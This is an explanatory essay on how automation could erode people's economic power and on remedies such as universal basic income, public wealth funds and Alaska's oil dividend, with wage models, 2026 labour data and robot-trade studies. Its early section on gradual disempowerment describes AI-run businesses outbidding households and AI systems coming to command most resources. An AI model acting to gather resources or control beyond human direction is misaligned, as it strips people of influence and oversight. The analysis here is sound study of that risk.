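# Economic arrangements for keeping people in control as automated production spreads across the world

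## How work gives people economic power, and how automation could remove it

Automated production means making goods or services with AI systems and robots that need little or no human labour. Robots have welded car bodies for decades, but economists and AI researchers now discuss a much larger version, in which machines do most productive work and firms can locate that work in any country and sell the results anywhere. Most people live on their own pay or that of someone in their household, and they could lose that income. Employers and governments also need people who work, which gives ordinary people influence over both, and they could lose that too.

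Economists, politicians and technologists have proposed ways to protect people if this happens. Universal basic income (UBI) would pay everyone the same regular cash sum, without conditions. Public wealth funds would own assets, such as shares in automated firms, on behalf of a whole population, while universal basic capital (UBC) would put such assets in each person's own name. Other proposals would tax automation, organise industry so that people keep valued roles in it, or commit countries to share what automated production earns. Each is meant to replace something that work now provides.

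### What a wage does besides pay the rent

By spending what they earn, people have a small influence on what the economy makes. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses coffee as an example. Farmers, agricultural scientists, hauliers and baristas all help produce a cup, mostly out of self-interest, and it reaches the customer because the customer can pay for it. Most customers can pay because other people find their work worth buying.

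Work also gives people power because they can refuse to do it. A strike hurts an employer because output stops and a new workforce is hard to find at short notice. A single worker can apply milder pressure by leaving for a competitor or refusing to enter an industry they think is harmful.

Governments also depend on their people for taxes on work, for officials and, in wartime, for soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this dependence pushed states towards more inclusive institutions over centuries. For example, rulers who need educated workers have a reason to build schools even if they care little about the pupils.

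Economists measure the weight of work in the economy by the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, as wages, salaries and benefits. The capital share is the part that goes to the owners of assets, as profit, interest and rent. If a bakery earns £100 after paying for its flour and electricity, and £60 of that goes to the staff, its labour share is 60% and its capital share is 40%. The labour share can fall while wages rise. If the bakery buys a better oven, earns £200 and pays its staff £80, the staff are better off even though their share has dropped to 40%. The £80 is their income, but their bargaining power has more to do with the 40%.

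### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues, a group of AI researchers, are concerned that people could slowly lose influence without any sudden takeover or plot by machines. They apply this idea to culture and states as well, but their economic argument doesn't depend on those parts. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year), and by their figures the labour share, the part of income that goes to workers, has stayed near 60% for over a century. Households therefore buy most of the output and receive most of the income as pay, which keeps production roughly in line with what people want. Nothing guarantees this, because markets supply whatever someone will pay for. Kulveit and colleagues give human trafficking as an example of an industry that survives because it has paying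 customers.

The next claim is that AI differs in kind from earlier machines. Calculators took over arithmetic but left people to decide which calculations were worth doing. AI systems increasingly do both. Weavers and clerks whose jobs disappeared could move to more complex work, but a system that competes across nearly all thinking work removes most of those options.

Firms would automate mainly because their rivals would. A firm that keeps people in every decision will be slower and more expensive than one that does not, and will eventually lose its customers. Firms can also copy a trained AI system for the price of the computing, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must meet minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions for people, with few equivalent costs for machines. Expectations of automation also encourage it. A student who thinks machines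 will soon do the accounts is less likely to study accountancy, and firms are less likely to train her. A few years later there are fewer good accountants, which gives firms another reason to automate.

At this point the labour share falls, and household spending power falls with it unless some other income replaces wages. Strikes become less effective when employers can use machines instead, as do boycotts when the boycotters account for a smaller share of sales. AI systems also make more of the decisions about hiring, investment and suppliers, so people are involved in fewer economic decisions.

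Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off but control a shrinking part of the economy. They may live comfortably on income from shares or state payments while most economic activity goes into things like computing infrastructure that serves no human purpose they would recognise. GDP would still look excellent. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet even their basic needs or influence decisions about them. AI-run businesses could outbid households for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing more expensive even as the economy grows. Suppliers could also let the infrastructure behind those goods decay because other customers pay more.

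This argument rests on proposed mechanisms, with little measurement behind it, and it depends heavily on AI substituting for people across nearly all tasks. If people still did a large share of the work, the loop between pay and spending would continue. Even with a labour share of zero, consumer spending could stay at 70% of GDP if every household owned a sizeable share of the machines. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership or redistribution could keep people prosperous, but answer that AI systems might still come to command most resources. That would require human owners to stop directing their property or lose control of it, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. For people who own little, the loss of wages would be enough to disempower them, whoever controlled the machines.

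### Whether wages would survive

Many economists doubt that automation will remove people's economic power, because earlier waves of technology destroyed particular jobs but left people with work and rising pay. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents a model that shows what the disagreement depends on. Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can perform every task humans can.

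One economic model divides work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, preferably measured by the amount of computing a machine needs to do each task. Both people and machines can do tasks below a certain level of complexity, and only people can do those above it. That level rises as computing improves. Producing finished goods requires all the tasks, and doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

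In this model, early automation raises wages because cheap machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. Beyond a certain point, further automation lowers wages because displaced workers crowd into a shrinking set of tasks that only humans can do. Investment counteracts this fall, since adding machines makes human labour scarce again. Korinek and Suh describe the result as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

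If there is no upper limit to how complex human tasks can be, some work always remains, and wages can rise forever as long as automation does not advance too fast. In Korinek and Suh's main case, the speed limit is (A − ρ − δ)/η, where A is productivity, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, δ is how fast machines wear out and η is how strongly households prefer steady consumption. Their illustrative values (0.5, 0.04, 0.1 and 2) put the limit at 18%. If machines take over more than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, wages end up stuck at a floor. Between 9% and 18%, wages keep rising and the labour share tends towards 100%, because people supply the only scarce input. The "business-as-usual" scenario assumes 1% a year, and wages then grow at about 2% a year, much as they have in rich countries over the past century.

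If task complexity has a ceiling because the human brain has finite computing capacity, automation eventually reaches it and wages collapse, however much people save or invest. Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario puts full automation 20 years away, and their aggressive scenario puts it five years away. In the baseline scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year, but wages drop to the level that an equivalent amount of machinery would earn. The model's starting values imply a wage of about 1.4 units of output, and the floor is 0.5, nearly two thirds lower. In an intermediate scenario, machines rapidly take over a large block of tasks, perhaps most office work, and leave a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse, then recover once investment has caught up, which takes until about the ninth year in the simulation.

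Innovation has regularly created tasks that nobody did before, which supports economists who expect new work to appear. Korinek and Suh reply that most new jobs recombine old elements. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI systems, looked new, but it consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it. A machine that can do each of those can do the new job as soon as it appears. This reply is strong if tasks do break down that way, but nobody has shown that they all do.

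A better hope for wages may be that people will want humans to do some jobs even when machines could do them well. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs", giving priests and judges as examples, and find that with enough of them wages could keep growing after full automation becomes technically possible. The result is bleaker when they add an input that nobody can manufacture, such as minerals. Scarce materials then hold back investment, and wages eventually fall to the return on capital even if human tasks never run out.

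The model has a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so when wages collapse, it gains more as an owner than it loses as a worker. Real households own very unequal amounts of capital. Whether most people would be rich or poor in the low-wage scenarios therefore depends on who owns the capital, which several of the proposed arrangements would change.

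### The evidence in late 2026

The American labour share fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That figure is preliminary and covers non-farm businesses. Across the whole economy, pay and benefits fell to 49.6% of gross domestic income from a peak of about 58% in 1970, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. The two measures count different things, but both have dropped, which is hard to reconcile with the century of stability that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The economist Brent Neiman, in *Why Labor’s Share of Wealth Is Shrinking*, recalls that textbooks once treated a stable share as a law of nature. He and his co-researchers found that the share was below its historical level in most countries they examined,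 and that it had generally fallen most where the price of computing and communications equipment had fallen most. He thinks technology is the most likely main cause, while others stress globalisation, weaker unions and the rise of very large firms. The American decline began in the 1970s, long before generative AI. Average hourly pay still rose 1.0% after inflation over the past year, while output per hour rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

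The most suggestive sign of an AI effect is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked monthly records from the payroll company ADP for between 3.5 and 5 million American employees. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations whose tasks AI can most readily do. Yet employment of people aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in other work, because employers hired fewer of them rather than dismissing more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have isolated the effect of AI, since the gap shrinks once they allow for education and some of the divergence predates ChatGPT. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*,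 found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Both findings can be true, because a graduate who gives up on programming and takes a job in a shop is not unemployed. Between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, gives a similar 18%, which becomes 32% when larger employers count for more. Among executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, over 90% reported no effect of AI on employment in the past three years, and the average expectation was a fall of 0.7% over the next three, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), a Japanese trade-press report.

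None of this amounts to relative or absolute disempowerment. American employers still hired 5.4 million people in September 2026 and laid off 1.6 million, according to official figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Consumer spending remains around 70% of GDP. A sceptic can fairly add that the labour share has already fallen a long way while households have kept their central role as buyers, so the two are less closely linked than the argument for gradual disempowerment implies.

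There are two reasons not to put much weight on that. First, the columnist Jamie McGeever observes in *Can productivity boom lift US workers' record low share of GDP?* that rising asset prices and dwindling savings have been holding up consumption, and that the wealthiest Americans may account for most of it. The 70% can therefore stay the same while fewer people account for it. Second, in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario, wages rise slightly for some years before they collapse, so we would expect decent wage growth in 2026 whether or not the ceiling exists. It is too early for the labour-market data to settle the matter, and most firms have barely begun to use the technology.

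### Four tests for whatever replaces wages

A wage gives a worker money and some bargaining power for as long as an employer needs the work. The tests below cover income, control, durability and reach separately, because a replacement for wages might do well on one and fail on the others.

The simplest test is whether the arrangement gives people enough income to live on. A monthly payment that covers rent and food passes, but a yearly payment that covers a week's groceries fails, however fairly the government distributes it.

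People have control over production when they have a say in what automated firms make and on what terms. For example, if a town's water company runs without staff, residents have some control if they elect its board. A yearly rebate on their bills would give them income from the company but no say in how it treats the river. Formal rights of control are not enough, since owners can lose actual control of firms that AI systems run.

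Wages are hard to withdraw because an employer who stops paying them soon has no workers. A state benefit is easier to withdraw if parliament can cancel it in a single annual budget, and critics say state payments only shift people's dependence from the employer to the state. A benefit that only a referendum can abolish is safer, but it still relies on the government to obey the result.

An arrangement has reach if it still works when production and profits cross borders. Wages have always had some reach, since a seamstress in Dhaka earns money from shirts that people buy in Hamburg. If automated factories in Germany made the shirts instead, and Germany taxed those factories and paid the proceeds to its own residents, the seamstress would get nothing. If the owners then moved the machines to a country without the tax, German residents might get nothing either.

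## How automated production spreads between countries and who receives the income

A German retailer buys shirts from Dhaka because Bangladeshi wages are low enough to offset shipping costs. Automation makes wages matter much less in that decision, and the effects differ for physical goods and AI services.

A highly automated factory still needs materials, energy and a site, and someone has to transport its goods to the buyer. AI services, such as software that answers customers' questions or prepares accounts, run in data centres, buildings full of specialised AI chips. Customers use these services over the internet, so distance adds almost nothing to the price, and a data centre in one country can serve buyers in dozens of others.

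### How a firm chooses where to produce

Suppose a firm sells shoes in a rich country and can make them either there or in a poor country. Materials, energy and machinery cost 60 per pair in both places. Labour costs 40 in the rich country and 8 in the poor one, and shipping costs 10. Making the shoes at home costs 100 and importing them costs 78, so the firm imports.

Then machines take over most of the work, and the labour cost per pair falls to 5 in the rich country and 1 in the poor one. A pair now costs 65 to make at home and 71 to import. Labour in the poor country still costs a fifth as much, but this now saves only 4 per pair, down from 32, while shipping still costs 10. If the factory in the poor country does not automate, its shoes still cost 78, which leaves it even further behind.

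The example assumes that all costs except labour are the same in both countries. If cheap electricity and land brought these other costs down to 53 in the poor country, importing would again be cheaper, at 64. But these costs could also be higher in the poor country, because robots need specialists to install and maintain them. Faber (2020), in *Robots and Reshoring*, cites an estimate that this work adds 40% to 150% to the price of a robot, and argues that the specialists are easier to find in the United States than in Mexico.

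A tariff, or tax on imports, raises the cost of producing abroad. Before automation, the rich country would have needed a tariff of about a third of the factory price of 68 to make home production competitive, but after automation it needs none.

Taxes on profit can lead a firm to choose the more expensive factory. If a pair of shoes sells for 100 after automation, the firm earns a profit of 35 by making it at home and 29 by making it abroad. With a 25% tax at home and a 5% tax abroad, it keeps 26.25 at home and 27.55 abroad, so it produces abroad. Tax rates matter more when profits are larger, and governments use them to compete for factories, within the limits that the global minimum tax sets for large multinationals.

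AI services have no shipping cost to protect local producers. An overseas call centre competes mainly on wages, so it loses its advantage when software handles the calls. Electricity prices, the supply of chips and data laws then have more influence on where the work happens. AI also turns services that people used to buy locally into partial imports. *Burning the Bridge* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) gives the example of an accounting firm that hands its routine work to a foreign AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself. The clients are still local, but part of what they pay now goes abroad.

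### Where firms are installing robots

Factories installed 603,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and China accounted for 59% of them. These figures come from the annual count by the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, as reported in *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (Popa, 2026). About 5 million robots are now at work, more than twice as many as seven years ago. The country figures below come from the same count, as reported in InfoCom's *Στα 5 εκατ. τα βιομηχανικά ρομπότ που λειτουργούσαν παγκοσμίως το 2025* (2026).

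| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |
| Mexico | under 5,200 | −7% |
| Brazil | almost 4,300 | +38% |

China became the world's largest manufacturer on low wages and now installs more robots than all other countries combined, although economists used to describe robots as something rich countries adopted and poorer countries competed against. India, Mexico and Brazil together installed about 20,000 in a year, fewer than China installs in an average month. About half of Brazil's went to car plants, and the International Federation of Robotics thinks investment by Chinese carmakers probably explains the jump in Brazil's installations.

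China still has far fewer robots per worker than the leading countries. The International Federation of Robotics reports 1,220 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees in South Korea and 166 in China. These figures include robots such as welding arms on production lines full of people, so they are only a rough guide to how little labour a factory needs.

### What robots have done to poorer exporters

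The clearest evidence of harm comes from Mexico, where many plants assemble American parts and send the finished goods back. Faber compared local labour markets there between 1990 and 2015. He estimated each area's exposure to American robots from the number of robots each US industry installed, that industry's initial reliance on Mexican imports, and the share of local people who made exports for it. American firms might have automated for reasons connected with Mexico, so he used robot adoption in other countries to isolate the effect of the technology.

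In a Mexican area with average exposure to automation abroad, the share of people in work grew by 0.43 percentage points less than it would have with no exposure. Across Mexico this amounts to about 270,000 fewer jobs, with the heaviest losses among factory machine operators with little schooling. Exports and the number of exporting plants fell by similar amounts. This supports the explanation that firms moved production back home, known as reshoring, although Faber notes that some of this production may never have moved to Mexico.

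Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler (2019), in *Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?*, studied Mexican exports by municipality from 2004 to 2014. One more American robot per thousand workers, about twice the actual increase over those years, lowered growth in exports per worker to the United States by 6.7%. They found no effect on overall wage employment, so the evidence is stronger for lost exports than for lost jobs.

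*Robots, Tasks, and Trade* (Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers, 2020) covered more countries and reached a more hopeful result. It used two decades of data on trade and robots by country and industry. To separate the effect of robots from other changes in trade, it predicted robot use from a country's labour costs, the share of an industry's workers in tasks that robots could do, and the worldwide stock of robots. A 10% rise in robot density in richer countries was associated with a 6.1% rise in imports from poorer countries in the same industry and an 11.8% rise in exports to them, so the richer countries' net imports fell by 5.7%.

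Most of the extra imports were parts and components. In the shoe example, suppose the soles come from the poor country and account for 15 of the 60 in other costs. Cheaper shoes sell in larger numbers, so the home factory orders more soles, even though the poor country has lost the assembly work. In simulations, Bastos and colleagues found that this extra demand, along with lower prices, would probably leave people in poorer countries better off overall.

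Other studies found that automation and trade grew together. Stapleton and Webb (2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016 and found that robots increased their imports from lower-income countries and the number of affiliates they had there. Dijkstra and Wacker (2025), in *Robots, shoring patterns, and employment*, examined 15 industries in 35 countries over the decade before 2018. Industries that added robots grew, and their purchases from domestic and foreign suppliers grew by roughly the same proportion.

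These findings conflict less than they seem to. Faber points out that Artuc and his co-authors find no rise in imports from poorer countries when they look only at the United States, which is Mexico's main customer. Robots seem to have hurt places where workers did the same tasks, and to have helped suppliers of parts by increasing output.

The parts trade might not survive much deeper automation. These studies all cover years when robots did a limited set of tasks and people still made most of the components. If machines could make soles with almost no labour, the shoe firm would repeat its calculation and might well make them at home too. The Mexican results may therefore be the better guide to an economy in which machines do most productive work, though nobody has data from such an economy.

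### Countries that grew by exporting manufactures

Several East Asian economies became richer by moving workers into export factories. The factories needed many workers, and the exports earned the foreign currency to pay for imports. *Industrial Automation and Jobs in an Emerging Economy* (Arias, César and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard development model and asks whether it can survive automation. The paper studies Vietnam, where the number of robots per thousand manufacturing workers grew more than thirtyfold between 2010 and 2022.

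Arias and colleagues compared districts from 2014 to 2020, estimating each district's exposure to robots from its earlier mix of industries and worldwide trends in robot use. One more robot per thousand workers raised a district's employment by 6% to 9% and average wages by 2% to 4%. Exports also grew faster, which suggests that lower costs brought in enough foreign orders to make up for the jobs lost to robots.

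Skilled workers received most of the gains. Low-skilled workers lost formal jobs and moved into informal work or to other districts. The number of jobs grew, but the share of people in work didn't rise because newcomers increased the population too. Since the comparison is between districts, it cannot show how much Vietnam gained as a whole, although neighbouring districts seem to have benefited as well.

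Vietnam already had foreign investors, export contracts and industrial parks when robots arrived. A country that starts to industrialise now has to compete with robots in Vietnam and China as well as those in rich countries. It may also pay more for its machines. *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia* (Che, Xin and Yoshida, 2026) uses an economic model to show that AI could open a temporary but possibly long-lasting gap between well-prepared economies, which gain early, and others, which adopt late and face rising costs of capital. In the shoe example, more expensive borrowing would push the poor country's other costs above 60.

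In 2021, Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz studied how automation could worsen developing countries' international position. A country with many workers and little capital tends to export goods that take a lot of labour to make. When machines elsewhere make those goods cheaply, the price falls, and the country has to export more to pay for the same imports. Its workers could become poorer even if no machine replaces them at home.

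Office work is also at risk. The International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, and the World Bank examined exposure to generative AI in 135 countries that have about two thirds of the world's workers between them. According to Digital Watch's *ILO and World Bank paper says GenAI may deepen labour-market divides*, they found that overall exposure is greater in rich countries, but warned that disruption may reach poorer countries before the productivity gains do. Weak digital infrastructure is one of the main reasons.

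### Where the income goes

In the shoe example, when production moves home, workers in the poor country lose 8 per pair and workers in the rich country gain 5, far less than the 40 they would have earned before automation. The firm's cost per pair falls from 78 to 65. Buyers receive most of this saving of 13 if the firm's rivals automate too and compete on price; otherwise shareholders receive it.

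The shareholders of an automated factory may live in another country. Bastos and colleagues' model assumes that residents of the automating country own its robots, so the rental income stays there, which helps explain why that country gains. In Vietnam, foreign-owned firms led the adoption of robots and drew workers away from domestic companies. Vietnamese workers and suppliers received income from those factories, but most of the profits belonged to foreign owners.

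A customer's payment for an AI service goes first to the company that provides it. That company pays for computing in data centres, whose operators pay for chips, buildings and electricity. Whatever each company has left belongs to its shareholders.

Hardware suppliers are among the clearest winners so far. Georgieva (2026), head of the International Monetary Fund, writes in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* that investment in AI is lifting growth in the short run, especially in the United States and the Asian countries that supply the equipment. Marzouk (2026), in *L'essor de l'IA va-t-il creuser les inégalités entre pays*, lists Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Mexico and Malaysia among the technology exporters that benefit. Mexico may therefore have both lost assembly work to American robots and gained orders from American data centres. Those orders would shrink if investors decided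 that they had built enough data centres.

Countries that host data centres probably receive a smaller share of the income. They gain construction work, rent, electricity sales and some local tax, but a finished data centre employs few people for its cost. A host that neither taxes the profits nor owns part of the business has little claim on the income the chips generate. Host countries also have to supply the power, which may raise their own households' bills.

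Georgieva describes the AI industry as highly concentrated, with the largest data-centre companies investing in AI developers that then buy computing from them. She notes that investors hold sizeable AI assets across borders. A teacher in the Netherlands can therefore earn part of an American firm's profit through her pension fund, but a farm labourer in Malawi with no pension cannot. Most countries host no leading AI firm, and Hertz, an economist at University College London, asks who would fund their citizens' incomes if machines replaced local workers while the profits went to California, Seattle or Shenzhen.

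People who use AI gain as well, in time or lower prices. In the IMF working paper *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, Fan and Nguyen (2026) estimate that the time AI currently saves is worth $2.7 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP, when valued at the cost of the labour. The estimate is based on records of how people use the AI developer Anthropic's products, so it is an indication of scale at best. It also does not show who benefits, because an hour saved may mean a shorter day for the employee, a smaller payroll for the employer or a lower bill for the customer.

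### Whether cheap access would spread the gains

Some technologists argue that ownership matters less if everyone can use AI cheaply. A village clinic with a good AI medical assistant on a phone is better off, whoever owns the company behind it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, strengthen this case because users do not have to pay the developer for each use. However, users still need chips and electricity, or must rent computing power from someone who has both.

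So far, people in poorer countries have made narrow use of AI. Fan and Nguyen measured how concentrated the value of AI use is among occupations. A score near 1 means that a small group of professionals generates almost all of the value. Developing economies scored close to 1.0, while rich countries averaged between 0.4 and 0.5. Fan and Nguyen identify the lack of English as an official language as one obstacle. Unreliable electricity is another. Almost a third of rural schools in sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable supply, according to Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth*, which covers the World Bank's latest *World Development Report*.

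Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, another IMF paper, modelled the world economy and found that AI could raise growth in advanced economies by more than twice as much as in low-income ones. When they improved poorer countries' preparedness and access to the technology, the difference shrank but did not disappear. Part of the reason, according to OECD researchers in *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025), is that AI's gains arise mostly in knowledge-intensive services, which make up little of the economy in poorer countries.

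Even where everyone uses AI, a country's income can fall. Levy Yeyati models a small economy that sells some products abroad and provides other services only to its own residents. With balanced trade, the country's total spending is

E = (1 − μT) × YT / (γT + γN × μN)

where YT is its output of goods and services that can be traded internationally. γT and γN are the shares of spending that go on those products and on local services, and μT and μN are the shares of each sector's revenue that go to foreign suppliers of AI agents.

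Suppose that a country produces 100 units of tradable output, devotes 30% of its spending to tradable products and 40% to local services, and uses no foreign AI agents. Its total spending is 100 / 0.3, or about 333. If local services then pay 10% of their revenue to foreign agents and nothing else changes, spending falls to 100 / 0.34, or about 294. The country has to earn the money for those payments by exporting, and AI accountants serving local clients do not bring in exports. Exporters that use agents, by contrast, can sell more abroad, which helps to pay for the agents.

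Levy Yeyati's strongest results apply once wages have dropped to the lowest level people will accept, so that displaced workers lose paid hours. Using more foreign agents in local services then always reduces current income if the suppliers' costs stay the same. Output after paying for the agents, measured at constant prices, can still rise if local buyers keep enough of the saving. With Brazil's accounts as a reference, this output falls if suppliers keep more than about 15% of the saving, however cheap the agents are to run. For exporters, the threshold is about 66%.

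Nobody knows what share suppliers will keep. Levy Yeyati used accounts for Brazil and Mexico from before generative AI and varied the unknown quantities, so his thresholds show what the outcome depends on, but not which side of them a country is on. Cheaper services may also let residents consume more even as their income falls. That is the best argument for cheap access, and it is strongest when many suppliers compete or local firms can run open-weight models.

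Lower prices help only people who still have money to spend. If automation halves the price of goods that make up 40% of a household's budget, the household saves a fifth of what it spends, but this does not help a family that has lost its only income. Users also have no say in what the suppliers build. Low prices may not last either, because a country that stops training its own accountants or support staff finds it harder to go back to them. Levy Yeyati shows that foreign suppliers could then charge more when contracts come up for renewal.

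## Equal cash payments to everyone

The most direct way to help households that lose their wages is to give them another income, as a universal basic income (UBI) aims to do. Many welfare benefits shrink as a recipient earns more, so a mother who takes a part-time job may keep only a small part of her new wages. A UBI stays the same when she takes the job, and nobody has to check whether she is poor enough to qualify.

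A government could fund equal cash payments with taxes, by cancelling existing benefits, or with income from assets it owns, as Alaska does with its oil wealth. It could also create the money, but unless output grew just as quickly, prices would rise and cancel out much of the payment. The government also has to decide who is eligible. A scheme can include children or only adults, and one that pays only citizens leaves out migrants who may have lost the same jobs.

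The hardest choice may be which existing benefits to abolish to help pay for a universal basic income (UBI). The average American retirement pension is about $2,000 a month, so replacing pensions with a UBI of $1,000 would make most pensioners poorer. A disabled person who needs a carer could also lose if one flat sum replaced all her support. Keeping the larger benefits avoids this, but then most of the UBI's cost is new spending.

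### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has roughly 340 million residents and a GDP of about $31 trillion. Paying every resident $1,000 a month would cost about $4.1 trillion a year, or 13.2% of GDP. Paying only the 265 million or so adults would cost about $3.2 trillion, or 10%. All federal taxes together raise around 17% of GDP, so paying every resident would require raising them by roughly three quarters if the government cut no other spending.

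Most taxpayers would get some of that money back. Suppose, for simplicity, that every dollar of GDP is someone's taxable income and that a flat tax of 13.2% pays for the scheme. Average income is then about $91,000 per person. Someone with $40,000 pays about $5,300 and receives $12,000, gaining about $6,700. Someone with $200,000 pays about $26,400 and loses about $14,400 overall. The amount that moves from richer to poorer people is therefore well below $4.1 trillion. But the tax applies to every extra dollar anyone earns, which may discourage some work.

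The payment grows with the economy if the government fixes its share of GDP:

monthly payment = share of GDP × GDP / (12 × population)

If the population stays the same and output grows by 2% a year, 13.2% of GDP would give each person about $1,220 a month after ten years, in today's prices. If output grows by 18% a year, the rate Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario eventually reaches, the same share would give over $5,200 a month.

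A government could instead promise $1,000 a month and adjust it only for inflation. After ten years of 18% growth, recipients could still buy as much as before, but the payments would have shrunk to 2.5% of GDP, a clear case of relative disempowerment.

Even payments fixed at 13% of output would be small next to what people now earn from work. Pay and benefits make up about half of American income, or roughly $45,000 a year for each resident, including children and pensioners. If wages disappeared, output would have to grow nearly fourfold before 13% of it matched that amount. People would need the money as soon as wages fell, and growth might take years to catch up. The tax funding the payments would also have to fall on profits, because a tax on wages would raise less and less.

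### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid most of its residents an equal sum every year since 1982. The payment is too small to live on, but its history shows how decades of ordinary politics can affect a universal payment.

In 1976, with large oil revenues on the way, Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. According to the Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017), at least 25% of the state's royalties and similar income from minerals must go into the fund, which invests it. The state cannot spend the capital without another constitutional amendment. The aims were to save for the future and to stop politicians from wasting the money.

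Alaska's legislature decided in 1980 to share out some of the earnings of the state's Permanent Fund. Its first plan gave each adult $50 for every year of residence since statehood in 1959, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline*. The US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, so the legislature switched to equal payments, and the state sent out the first cheques, for $1,000 each, in June 1982.

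A formula in state law sets the size of the dividend. Officials take 21% of the fund's total net income over five years, halve that, and divide the result by the number of eligible people. If the fund earned $4 billion in each of the five years, 21% of the $20 billion total would be $4.2 billion, and half of that, $2.1 billion, would give 630,000 recipients about $3,300 each. Averaging over five years reduces the effect of market swings on the dividend but does not eliminate it. The dividend fell from $2,069 in 2008 to $878 in 2012, when the state was still following the formula.

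The dividend seems to have had little effect on how many Alaskans work. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compares Alaska with a "synthetic control", a weighted average of other states used to estimate what would have happened there without the dividend. It finds no effect on employment, but a rise of 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, in the share of people working part time. The paper suggests that spending the dividend creates enough local jobs to make up for any people who choose to work less. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell outside the state, which fits this explanation. The dividend is only one or two thousand dollars a year, so these results can't show how people would respond to a payment that covered the rent.

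In 2016 Alaska's legislature set aside $1.36 billion for dividends, as the formula required. The state had run deficits for several years, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money. Residents received $1,022 each. One current and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the money to go to residents automatically. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed, ruling that the constitution protects the fund's capital, but that the legislature must approve any spending of the earnings each year and the governor can veto it.

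The formula is still in the law, but politicians no longer have to follow it. Anchorage Daily News (2017) reported that lawmakers and Walker set that year's dividend at $1,100, far below the formula, and that Senate leaders set aside a proposal to write the formula into the constitution. The figures below come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*.

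| Year | Dividend | People paid | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | 470,897 | $471 million |
| 2000 | $1,964 | 583,633 | $1.15 billion |
| 2015 | $2,072 | 641,561 | $1.33 billion |
| 2016 | $1,022 | 638,178 | $652 million |
| 2020 | $992 | 630,937 | $626 million |
| 2022 | $3,284 | 625,912 | $2.06 billion |
| 2024 | $1,702 | 624,489 | $1.06 billion |

Alaska's 2025 dividend was $1,000, the lowest in real terms since the scheme began (Sorrell, 2025, *Alaska Legislature Adjourns After Passing Tight Budget And $1,000 PFD*). The governor's draft budget that year had included $3,900 for each resident and a $2.1 billion deficit (Alaska Public Media, 2025). Lawmakers closed the gap largely by cutting the payment.

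Alaska lawmakers had the same argument in 2026. The formula would have paid each resident about $3,650 at a cost of $2.4 billion, according to the Juneau Independent. A House committee proposed a similar sum, which would have taken nearly $1.5 billion from the state's savings. The full House cut it to $1,500 per person, which would have used about 15% of the state's general-purpose money, according to KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026). Senate leaders wanted $1,000. Residents got $1,200 each, including $200 for energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

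Senator Bert Stedman defended the lower figure by pointing to schools that were "literally falling apart", in KTOO's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). The Senate president, Gary Stevens, added that the fund already pays for most general state spending, and that without it residents would face an income or sales tax. Both points are reasonable, but paying $1,200 when the formula gives $3,650 costs a family of four $9,800, whatever its income. Economists compare such cuts to a regressive tax, which takes a larger share of income from people with less.

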